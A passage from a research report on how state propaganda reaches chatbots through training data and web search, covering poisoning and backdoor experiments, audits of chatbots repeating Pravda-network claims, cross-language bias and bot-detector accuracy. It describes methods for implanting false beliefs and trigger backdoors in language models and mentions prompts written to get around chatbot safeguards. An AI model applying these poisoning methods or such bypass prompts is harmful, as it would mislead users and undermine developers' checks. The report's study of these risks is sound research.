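Post-training reduced the effect more in larger models. Graf and colleagues report that the two largest models kept less than 15% of it, but this holds for both models only at the highest rate. At the lowest rate, the largest model kept 2.3 of 11.2 points, or about a fifth. It is unclear whether post-training erased the preference or just taught the models a style of answering in which it rarely appears.

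The format of the text also mattered. The figures above come from text laid out like a chat transcript, which a filter could easily find. When the researchers removed the question and answer labels, the text still moved the largest base model by 18.2 points at the highest rate. But after post-training, the score was 0.3 points below the clean model's, so no effect remained. In the smallest model, the unlabelled text left a slightly larger effect than the transcripts did. The trend suggests that stray comments would have little influence on the assistants people use, but this is an extrapolation, because those assistants have far more than 1.3 billion parameters and go through much longer post-training.

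Alber, Oermann and colleagues ran a similar test with medical misinformation in 2025. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where Oermann works, they simulated an attack on the Pile by adding AI-written falsehoods on selected medical topics. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly increase the risk of medical harm. The most popular open-source benchmarks could not identify the poisoned models.

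The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, but the falsehoods concerned only the chosen topics. If text on a topic made up 0.01% of a corpus and all the falsehoods were about that topic, they would replace a tenth of what the model read about it. According to Churina's results, that is enough to produce some false answers but not to make most answers false. The finding that benchmarks missed the damage is easier to apply to propaganda. A general test contains few questions on any one subject, so a developer could deploy a model with a distorted view of one war or vaccine and see no sign of it in the scores.

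### Variety, plausibility and apparent source

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how deeply a model can absorb a false claim. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote news articles, academic papers, textbooks and other documents consistent with that description. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. They did this for 24 claims, one at a time.

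One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers tested whether the model would use this claim when writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. For most claims, the trained models used the false information in such tasks. They also mostly kept to it when told that their training had included something false, and when a second model argued against them and pointed out contradictions.

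A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly named it as the error when asked to find what was false in a text. Using the law to solve problems is much stronger evidence of a change in belief than a wrong answer to one question, but the conflicting results show the limits of asking only once.

The variety of the documents was an important cause of the effect. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of the original description instead, the model applied the claim less widely. A campaign that publishes the same article on a hundred sites therefore gains less than you would expect from the number of pages, even if deduplication fails. Rewording the article would get more copies past deduplication, but the best results in this experiment came from different kinds of documents that gave background, supporting reasons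 and consequences. The Pravda network's copied news items contain little of this material. Fake think tanks and reference sites, like those in the Social Design Agency's plans, come closer to providing it.

Slocum and colleagues also compared claims of different plausibility. Invented recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, were easy to implant, and so were technical falsehoods that sound reasonable. Claims that contradict basic science tended to give way when the model was questioned. Propaganda mostly makes claims about events, such as what a politician said or how a battle went. However, the results for the most recent events overstate the effect of training. The real events, such as the fall of Syria's Assad government, had been surprising, so the unmodified model already considered many of the false versions more likely than the true ones.

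A claim's apparent source may also affect what a model says, but the best recent evidence comes from text in the prompt, not from training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured information attributed to governments and newspapers over information attributed to individuals and social media. Repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse this preference. If training works the same way, the Pravda sites benefit from looking like news portals, and a network of fake accounts can make up for its lack of authority by repeating its claims.

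A prompt can name the source of every statement, but in training a model has only the signs of the source that remain in the text. Text extraction removes logos but keeps datelines and a formal news style. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that models trained on conflicting claims favour the more frequent claim or the one from a more trustworthy-looking source. A well-written forgery that was also common would have both advantages.

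### Further training on state media

Waight and colleagues tested real propaganda instead of invented claims. They further trained Llama 2 13B on one of three collections: articles scripted by the Chinese state, other articles from state-controlled media, or ordinary web text from CulturaX. They then asked each model questions about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers were more favourable to the government than those of a Llama 2 model without the further training. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

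After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time. Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses* describes one of the larger changes. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China "is a democratic country" and referred to the term "people's democracy".

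The 80% counts how often the answer was more favourable, so a slightly warmer phrase counts as much as a reversal. It also includes an effect that is not specific to scripted news. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, the project's page on this experiment, all three collections made the answers more favourable, including the ordinary web text. The difference between scripted articles and CulturaX is therefore a better measure of what the scripts add than the difference between 80% and 50%.

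Ordinary Chinese web text might have this effect for at least two reasons. First, some of it repeats state media, as the match rate of 1.64% shows, and censorship removes much criticism of the government before anyone can crawl it. Second, Llama 2's original pretraining data contained very little Chinese, so even ordinary Chinese text could change its Chinese answers considerably. Waight and colleagues obtained similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, so the effect is not limited to one model.

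The training also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. Waight and colleagues attribute this to shared tokens. When two languages write a word with the same characters, training that changes how the model continues those characters can affect both languages. This supports the idea that the model learned associations with particular words as well as a general opinion of China's government.

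This experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model, but the amount needed in a full pretraining run could be very different. That part of the model's further training used only the 6,400 scripted articles. If they were spread evenly through the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, they would make up about one document in 30,000. The model would train on many other texts between scripted articles, and some of those texts would push its answers in other directions. But CulturaX contains 3.1 million documents that match state-coordinated media, almost 500 times as many as the experiment used.

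The order of the text matters because later training can partly overwrite earlier training. Souly and colleagues showed this with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Starting halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, they mixed poisoned documents into the training text until the backdoor worked almost every time. They then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents with clean ones, but they tested too few mixtures to identify a rule.

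In the experiments by Waight and by Slocum, the added text came at the end, so hardly any later training could have weakened its effect. Campaign text in a normal corpus is followed by the rest of pretraining and then post-training. Researchers who add text at the end also often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and both teams did so. This takes far less compute than pretraining a model with and without the text, but it is a different process, and its results may not match those from text scattered through pretraining.

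Concentrating poisoned documents does not always make them more effective, though. When Souly and colleagues put more of them into each training step, they needed more in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned text, because documents in the same step contribute to a single adjustment. The power of late, concentrated training more likely comes from the lack of competing text than from the closeness of the documents.

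Developers do something like late training in practice. They may refresh a model with newly crawled text, and many add a final stage of specially selected data. Propaganda in one of these stages would be closer to the experimental setup than propaganda in the main corpus. But the final stages consist mostly of text chosen to improve particular skills, as in Olmo 3's midtraining, so copied news items are probably less likely to get in.

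### Comparing the Pravda network with the experiments

The roughly 40,000 archived pages from the Pravda network's English-language site would make up 0.002% of a single crawl of 2 billion pages. That is twice the lowest rate in the experiments by Graf and by Alber, and about twelve times the rate at which Souly's backdoor worked in the largest model. The comparison is misleading, however, because the experimental texts all served a single purpose, while the Pravda pages cover the war, elections, energy prices and other topics reported by Russian state media. If 1% of the Pravda pages repeated a particular claim, those 400 pages would make up 0.00002% of the crawl, a fiftieth of the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested.

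The estimated effect changes again when the dose is counted in tokens instead of percentages. If each of the 400 pages contained 50 tokens about the claim, the model would read 20,000 tokens of it, a little less than the smallest dose in the table above, which moved a base model by 3 points. If every page supported the claim throughout and had the average length of a web document in Dolma 3, about 840 tokens, the total would be 336,000. A similar amount moved the base models by around 10 points. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17 because they count different amounts of each page as a statement of the claim.

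Even the lower figure is right only if every page reaches the model. The 40,000 pages were counted before filtering and deduplication, and the chance that a page of this kind is kept is unknown. Most corpora also combine many crawls, and the older crawls contain hardly any pages from this site, so including them would increase the 2 billion without adding much to the 40,000.

The network's effect could also be larger than the estimate suggests. The estimate covers only one of the network's sites and none of the outlets that it copies, even though an RT article and its Pravda copy push a model in the same direction. It also treats all languages as one body of text. Li and colleagues found that state media's share is far larger in some languages with little text online, so a number of articles that might be negligible in English could make up a substantial part of the training text in one of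 those languages.

The overall share also leaves out competing text, which had a large effect in Churina's experiments. Four hundred pages that repeat a claim would be 80% of the text about it if a hundred pages contradicted it, and 0.4% if a hundred thousand did. The overall share could be 0.002% in either case. To compare the network with those experiments, a researcher would have to pick one claim, search a filtered corpus for it in one language, and count the documents that repeat it and those that contradict it.

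## What audits of deployed chatbots show

Auditors question a finished chatbot, so the cause of an answer is hard to identify. A chatbot that repeats a false story from the Pravda network may have learned it in pretraining, found it on the web while answering, or picked it up from the user's question. Post-training may also have contributed, for example by making the chatbot too quick to agree with its user.

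### Separating the possible causes

The best way to tell whether a chatbot retrieved a falsehood or learned it in training is to ask the same question with web search on and off. If the falsehood appears only when search is on, the chatbot probably retrieved it. But many auditors use the ordinary chat page, where they may not control whether the chatbot searches. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that chatbots with a search tool don't always use it.

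The links under a chatbot's answer only partly show where the answer came from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites research that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the pages the summaries cited.

Dates provide another test, because a model cannot have learned a story in pretraining if somebody invented it after the training data was collected. The test works less well for accuracy in general. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 80% of claims made after its cutoff but only 73% of earlier ones. One possible reason is that a new claim can concern an old event that the model has already read about.

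Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by comparing an assistant with its base model, but companies rarely release the base models behind commercial chatbots. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) comes close by comparing four open models that share a base but were later trained for different language communities. The models were asked about ten contested narratives of the war in Ukraine, including denials of the atrocities at Bucha. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most firmly. The shared base cannot explain this difference, so a pro-Kremlin answer is weak evidence that a model was pretrained on a lot of Kremlin text.

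The prompt's effect is the easiest to measure because auditors can vary the wording. For *Talking points*, an ISD investigation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 300 answers about the war from four chatbots in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view. The figure rose to 24% when the user demanded material to support a fixed conclusion, such as sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

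### NewsGuard's audit and the data void study

The best-known audit is *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which NewsGuard published in March 2025. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to infoDOCKET (2025), the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%.

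These percentages correspond exactly to 151, 217 and 82 answers out of 450, which fits NewsGuard's usual method of three prompts per story. The first prompt is a neutral question about the story, and the second is a request for details that assumes the story is true. The third is written as if by someone who wants to spread the story, and sometimes includes instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. This third prompt measures how readily a chatbot writes propaganda on request more than what it tells ordinary users. The German broadcaster DW obtained unpublished figures, apparently also from NewsGuard, in which about 16% of answers to neutral or leading prompts were wrong. It is unclear which audits these figures cover, but they suggest that 33% overstates the risk to an ordinary user.

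*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a smaller test that Alyukov, Makhortykh and two colleagues ran on 22 April 2025. They gave 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and five asked about details so specific that they appeared only in Pravda stories. The researchers used four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but four of those used the link to support a falsehood.

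The researchers attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that few reliable pages cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly unreliable pages. All 34 answers with Pravda links responded to NewsGuard's prompts or to the researchers' own very specific ones, and the three broad prompts produced none. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

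This argument is weaker than it looks. The training experiments suggest that a false claim has the most influence when there is little other text on the subject, and a search engine is more likely to return a Pravda page when few other pages match the query. Even a very successful grooming campaign would therefore show its effects mainly on obscure topics, so the pattern fits a deliberate campaign as well as an accidental gap in coverage.

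Data voids also explain the Pravda links better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers in both cities, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood, so at least 17 of the false answers need another explanation. The researchers think the chatbots are unlikely to have invented the claims, partly because several gave false answers to the same prompts. But a prompt that suggests a falsehood could mislead several chatbots in the same way, and some of them may have learned the claim in training.

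Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules and for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also say that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunks separately, and The Decoder notes that some of these cited misleading sources. But without the scoring rules, outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard classified borderline answers. The later study's 416 answers come from only 52 pairings of a chatbot with a prompt, and repeated answers within a pairing were mostly alike, so they provide much less evidence than 416 independent answers would.

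The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than their headlines suggest. Sadeghi and Blachez say that the Pravda network is infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. In Lawfare, Sadeghi writes that disinformation exploits data voids, but treats grooming as a separate, deliberate attack. If a network fills a void with its own articles and a chatbot then retrieves them, both accounts are correct.

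Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed a model's parameters. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, cites NewsGuard's result as one reason to filter Russian-language training data. That result is not strong evidence for filtering, because the audit doesn't separate the effects of training from those of search, though there may be other good reasons to filter.

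### What later audits add

NewsGuard tested chatbots on claims from the Pravda network again two months later. Its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that they failed to counter the claims 24% of the time, including answers that avoided the question. Counted the same way, the March figure is 52% rather than 33%. This is a large improvement if the two sets of claims were equally difficult.

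Timing probably explains some of the differences between audits, because chatbots do worst when a false story is new. In a November 2025 test for UTS, Radina retried two of NewsGuard's prompts, including one about a claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks. Fact-checkers had had months to respond by then, so this doesn't show that NewsGuard's original result was wrong.

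Live search can make that problem worse. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Euronews (2025) reports that the story's makers imitated a Romanian news site and used an AI-generated recording of the speaker's voice, and that several of the chatbots linked to Pravda sites. Blocking a few addresses is not enough to prevent this. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped citing the Pravda sites directly in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform.

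Other investigations found few Pravda links. Only two appeared in ISD's 300 answers, although 18% of the answers cited some Russian state-attributed source. Openly state-owned outlets such as RT may therefore reach users through chatbots more often than the covert network does. FDD (2026), from a Washington think tank, offers a commercial explanation: many established newspapers have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media is free.

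*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports a more recent deterioration. The free version of Claude was tested on ten pro-Kremlin claims and repeated false information in three of 20 answers to typical users' prompts. Its sources included RT and three Pravda sites. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts. If the true rate were still 4%, about one in 23 samples of 20 answers would contain three or more such answers. This is moderate evidence of a change, but weaker than it seems because the 20 prompts included two about each claim.

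Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a Paris group that audits algorithms, suggested to NewsGuard that critical coverage may be part of the cause. Articles that expose the Pravda network often link to it, and those links may raise its sites in search rankings.

In a broader test in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, with one neutral and one leading question per story. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. They also had fewer complete failures than search engines. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that such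 questions are rare in normal use.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* also distinguishes unhelpful answers from false ones. It examines 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models repeated the fabrication in 3% of cases, rejected it in 81%, and would have left a user unsure in the other 16%. They rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which other outlets also cover, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

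This preprint includes some of the best evidence on training. When a fact-check was published before a model's training cutoff, the model tended to repeat its specific vocabulary. The analysis is exploratory and concerns corrections, not the propaganda itself, but it suggests that a small number of articles can affect a deployed model's answers about an obscure story.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers false news claims in general, not only those from governments. The results of these audits are hard to compare, as the table shows.

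| Audit | Tested | Chatbots or models | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | Early 2025 | 10 | 15 from the Pravda network | 34% repeated, 18% no response |
| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts on Kremlin claims | 5% repeated |
| NewsGuard | May 2025 | 10 | Pravda network claims | 24% repeated or no response |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 | 10 in the news, from any source | Over 28% repeated |
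| Marchl and colleagues | April 2026 | Claude only | 10 pro-Kremlin, typical prompts | 15% repeated |
| NPR | July 2026 | 6 | 15 from Russia, China or Iran | About 25% not debunked |
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | Not stated | 4 | 63 from influence operations | 3% repeated, 16% unclear |

### The same question in different languages

Besides repeating false stories, a chatbot can reflect propaganda by describing a government more warmly without saying anything provably false. Waight and colleagues tested for this with a blinded comparison of answers to Chinese and English prompts. Nine annotators rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

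The gap could have come from the researchers' choice of questions, so they repeated the test with real users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites. Language models judged the answers, and the same pattern appeared. Waight and colleagues also found it for questions about Russia and North Korea.

Retrieval is unlikely to explain these results. The researchers ran the original audits in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models. Claude could not search the web until March 2025, so at least for the Claude models, the difference between languages must have come from pretraining or post-training.

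A later NewsGuard audit shows that search can produce a similar gap. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English when given typical users' prompts. Mistral's chatbot said yes, citing Xinhua, when asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In English, it found no credible evidence of the petition. But three chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English, so this gap is less consistent than the one Waight and colleagues found. Set phrases from Chinese propaganda appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

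The final study by Waight and colleagues extends the comparison to 37 countries, testing answers in each country's language against answers in English. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of their language's speakers, so that a single government could plausibly shape much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press, the more strongly answers in its language favoured the government relative to answers in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, and in some cases answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

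### Do the results hold for newer models?

The team repeated these audits on models from 2026. *Model Audit* covers nine of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 828 prompts about leaders, countries and institutions. Software translated each answer into the other language, and a panel of six language models judged each pair in random order. Every model's answers were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Some judges were also among the models tested, but this shouldn't matter much because both answers in a pair came from the same model.

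Across countries, with about 135 prompts per country, the correlation between press freedom and the pro-government difference was −0.89, so a straight line would account for about 79% of the variation between countries ($0.89^2 \approx 0.79$). This is a strong relationship, but it concerns averages over many prompts and models, so it is weak evidence of how much any single answer changes. Press freedom is also correlated with democracy, wealth and the amount of text online, and the correlation alone cannot separate their effects.

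Li and colleagues counted state media by language, which allows a more direct test. If state media causes the difference, its share of a language's text should help predict how favourable the answers are, even among countries with similar press freedom.

The original audits sent refusals to the judges, who usually preferred the other answer. *Cross-National Audit*, which repeats those audits, instead leaves out any prompt that a model refused in either language. This change could affect the results because it removes a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's prompts but only 2.5% of GPT-5.5's. The figures for DeepSeek therefore cover a narrower and probably less sensitive set of questions.

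The newer models also completed far more of the distinctive state media phrases than the older ones did, but part of this increase may come from the method. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older models. They then looked for the best match anywhere in the output, and a longer output offers more places for a match. Larger models tend to memorize more, so the direction of the change is believable, but its size is uncertain.

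### Rival explanations for the language gap

Sincere opinion probably explains some of the gap. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, and a model trained on text from both groups would reflect their views even without propaganda. But nobody can observe uncensored opinion on the Chinese web, because the state removes criticism and supplies much of the remaining language. The training experiment supports a role for state media, since scripted articles shifted a model further than ordinary Chinese web text did. It cannot show how much of the gap in commercial models comes from scripts and how much from sincere opinion.

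Translation is a less convincing explanation. It could make Chinese answers seem more polite or English ones harsher, and the question may differ in tone between the two languages. The judges in the repetition read each pair in both languages, which reduces the first problem. More importantly, translation errors could produce the pattern across 37 countries only if they favoured governments mainly in countries without a free press, which seems unlikely.

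Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may train their assistants more thoroughly in English, including on how to discuss authoritarian governments critically. If that training carries over poorly to other languages, answers in those languages would stay closer to the base model's. The lack of a gap in countries with a free press is evidence against post-training being generally weaker outside English. But such training might matter only for questions about authoritarian governments, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing open base models with their assistants in several languages could settle this.

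Censorship rules explain some of the behaviour of Chinese models. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. But the rules do not explain why models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not subject to them at home, also favour China more in Chinese. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that researchers suspect this results from how companies train models and not from a direct attempt to manipulate them.

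DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a study needs to separate the developer from the language. The judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59% of the time, which makes it look less biased than its rivals. In fact, its English answers were already so favourable that there was little room for a gap. *Cross-Model Audit* corrects for this by placing all 18 combinations of model and language on one scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which combination $i$ beats combination $j$ with probability

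$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j},$$

where $\theta$ measures how favourable a combination's answers are. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks first in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. Against an average opponent, its answer would be the more favourable one in about $40/41$, or 98%, of comparisons.

Developers outside China may influence their models' answers in a similar but weaker way. Loaiza (2025) reports that five of six models rated press freedom in their developers' home countries more favourably than their ratings of other countries would predict. A model's answers about a government can therefore depend on the model's developer as well as the language of the question.

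### Covert networks and bots

No audit has yet shown that a covert network changed a deployed chatbot through its training data. Waight and colleagues provide good evidence about state-coordinated media, but much of that text was not covert. The Pravda links in Claude's and Copilot's answers show only that the chatbots retrieved those pages while answering. The same is true of a case in the July 2026 audit by Lin and Blachez, in which Copilot cited AmigoNews.net to support the story of the Taiwanese petition. The French agency VIGINUM had identified AmigoNews.net as one of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

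The evidence about automated accounts is even weaker. Auditors choose false claims by their content, and the same claim often circulates on state outlets, covert sites and social media at the same time. All 15 stories in NPR's test had spread on both websites and social platforms. Auditors therefore can't tell from a false answer which kind of text a model learned from. Grok cites individual posts on X, and ISD found that some came from RT journalists and pro-Russian influencers, but ISD did not test whether bots had written any of them.

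A more informative audit would start with claims that only a covert network had published, and confirm that Common Crawl had archived them. Researchers would then turn search off and ask two versions of a model about the claims, one with training data from before they appeared and one with data from after. If only the newer version favoured the claims, training would be the likely cause. Researchers would also need to test similar claims that nobody had published, because the newer model might have become more willing to agree with any claim.

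## How well bot detectors work on scraped social data

Developers can use bot detectors to help keep fake accounts' posts out of a corpus. Several detectors classify more than 95% of accounts correctly in published tests, but these tests mostly use accounts much like the ones the detector trained on, and bots make up a far larger share of the test accounts than of accounts on a real platform. On a platform where most users are people, much of what a detector flags is human writing.

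### What a detector takes in

The best-known detector is Botometer, which works on Twitter (now X). Version 4 describes each account with more than 1,000 numbers (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022, *Botometer 101*). Some come from the profile, such as the account's age and the length of its screen name. Others describe when the account posts, which accounts it is connected to, and how it writes, including the number of verbs and the mood of its tweets. To calculate these numbers, Botometer needs the account's 200 latest tweets and other people's tweets that mention it.

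Developers train a detector on accounts already labelled as bots or humans. Botometer's labels come from 14 datasets, which include purchased fake followers, self-declared bots, celebrities, and accounts that people judged by hand. Training produces a random forest, a large set of decision rules that each use a few features to classify an account as "bot" or "human". The more rules classify the account as a bot, the closer its score is to 1. Botometer version 4 combines several forests, each specialised for one type of bot.

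Along with a score, Botometer gives users a probability by estimating what share of the accounts with at least that score are bots, based partly on an assumption about how common bots are. The score itself is not a probability, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that an account has a 70% chance of being a bot. In an example from Yang and colleagues, 90% of accounts that score above 0.96 are bots. They call the other 10% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of all humans whom a detector flags, which can be a very different number.

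### Precision, recall and the share of bots

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots, and recall is the share of bots that the detector flags. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of $N$ accounts are bots, that the detector's recall is $r$, and that it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the humans. It then flags $r\pi N$ bots and $f(1-\pi)N$ humans, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

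The formula shows why a detector can rarely misjudge a human and still have low precision. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer every day for three months in 2019. Their 4,134 accounts belonged to American and German politicians, to bots that mostly declared themselves as such, and to people and bots from one of Botometer's own training datasets. They resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and flagged every account that scored above 0.76, a threshold that an earlier study had used. Precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.2. Solving the formula for $f$ gives

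$$f = \frac{r\pi(1-\text{precision})}{\text{precision}\,(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.2 \times 0.15 \times 0.41}{0.59 \times 0.85} \approx 0.025.$$

Botometer flagged about one in 40 human accounts as bots, but 41% of the accounts it flagged were human. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to a platform with 100 million accounts.

| | 15% bots | 5% bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots flagged | 3.0 million | 1.0 million |
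| Bots missed | 12.0 million | 4.0 million |
| Humans flagged | 2.1 million | 2.3 million |
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.30 |

If 5% of accounts are bots, seven in ten flagged accounts belong to people, even though the detector itself has not changed. The 15% figure is also uncertain because it comes from an earlier version of Botometer. The 0.59 figure therefore illustrates the problem but does not measure the tool's precision on Twitter as a whole.

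The most common measure of a detector's quality, AUC, doesn't reflect this problem. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so it doesn't depend on how common bots are. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reduced the share of bots from 40% to 15%, the AUC stayed at 0.85, while a similar summary of precision across all thresholds fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

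### German accounts, changing scores and the developers' reply

Botometer did worse on German politicians. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined them with the self-declared bots, again at 15% bots, precision was 0.24 and recall was 0.1. By the formula, the detector flagged about 5.6% of the politicians. The recall reveals nothing about German bots, because most of the bots in this test wrote in English. (The researchers had found only 27 German ones.)

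In the clearest comparison, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested how well Botometer could tell the same set of bots from American and from German politicians. The AUC was 0.93 with the Americans and 0.77 with the Germans, even though they used a score that ignores language features. The gap is possibly because Botometer had trained mostly on English-speaking accounts, but inactivity may matter as much. The researchers checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found some automation in only one account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted, so Botometer had little data to judge them by.

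Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above the 0.76 threshold on some days and below it on others, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the American ones. Botometer bases its score on an account's latest tweets, so the result depends on when it is run. A developer who scores an account years after collecting its posts is scoring different posts from those in the corpus.

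Botometer's developers accuse some critics of cherry-picking small groups of accounts that detectors often misclassify, then concluding that no detector works. The charge doesn't fit Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study well, since they deliberately chose accounts that a person could easily classify. The developers also improved the tool, and version 4 has an AUC of 0.99 when trained on some of the labelled accounts and tested on the rest. They added the accounts from their critics' studies to the training data, which probably corrected errors on those accounts but means they can no longer be used as an independent test. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 is better overall, but say the problems with other languages and changing scores remain.

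The developers advise checking a threshold against hand-labelled accounts from the dataset being studied, or comparing whole distributions of scores instead. In their example, likely bots wrote a larger share of the tweets about the cryptocurrency $SHIB than of those about Apple stock when the threshold was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7. Comparing distributions may not solve this problem, because Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with the same share of bots can have differently shaped distributions.

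Botometer no longer checks accounts live. According to *Botometer X Python API*, a June 2024 notice from OSoMe, the research group behind the tool, the current version looks up scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*. A developer could therefore look up many of the accounts in a set of tweets from 2020, but would need the profile and recent posts of any account created after mid-2023 to score it.

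### What detectors learn from their labels

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, give a more basic reason to doubt high test scores. They tried to classify the accounts in 11 public datasets with a few yes/no questions. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used datasets, always answering "bot" would have been right 76% of the time. A single question classified 98% of accounts correctly, and the best neural network did only two percentage points better.

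The human accounts in this dataset came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters through Twitter, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake". A detector trained on this data can get an excellent score by labeling accounts that have used the word as human and the rest as bots.

Other datasets have similar shortcuts. On TwiBot-2020, classifying accounts only by whether Twitter had verified them is right 82% of the time, within five points of the best detector. The dataset was collected starting from well-known verified users, and verified accounts were automatically labelled as human. In a dataset from 2011, an account's creation date is a strong clue, probably because Twitter deleted spam accounts so quickly that most of those collected were new.

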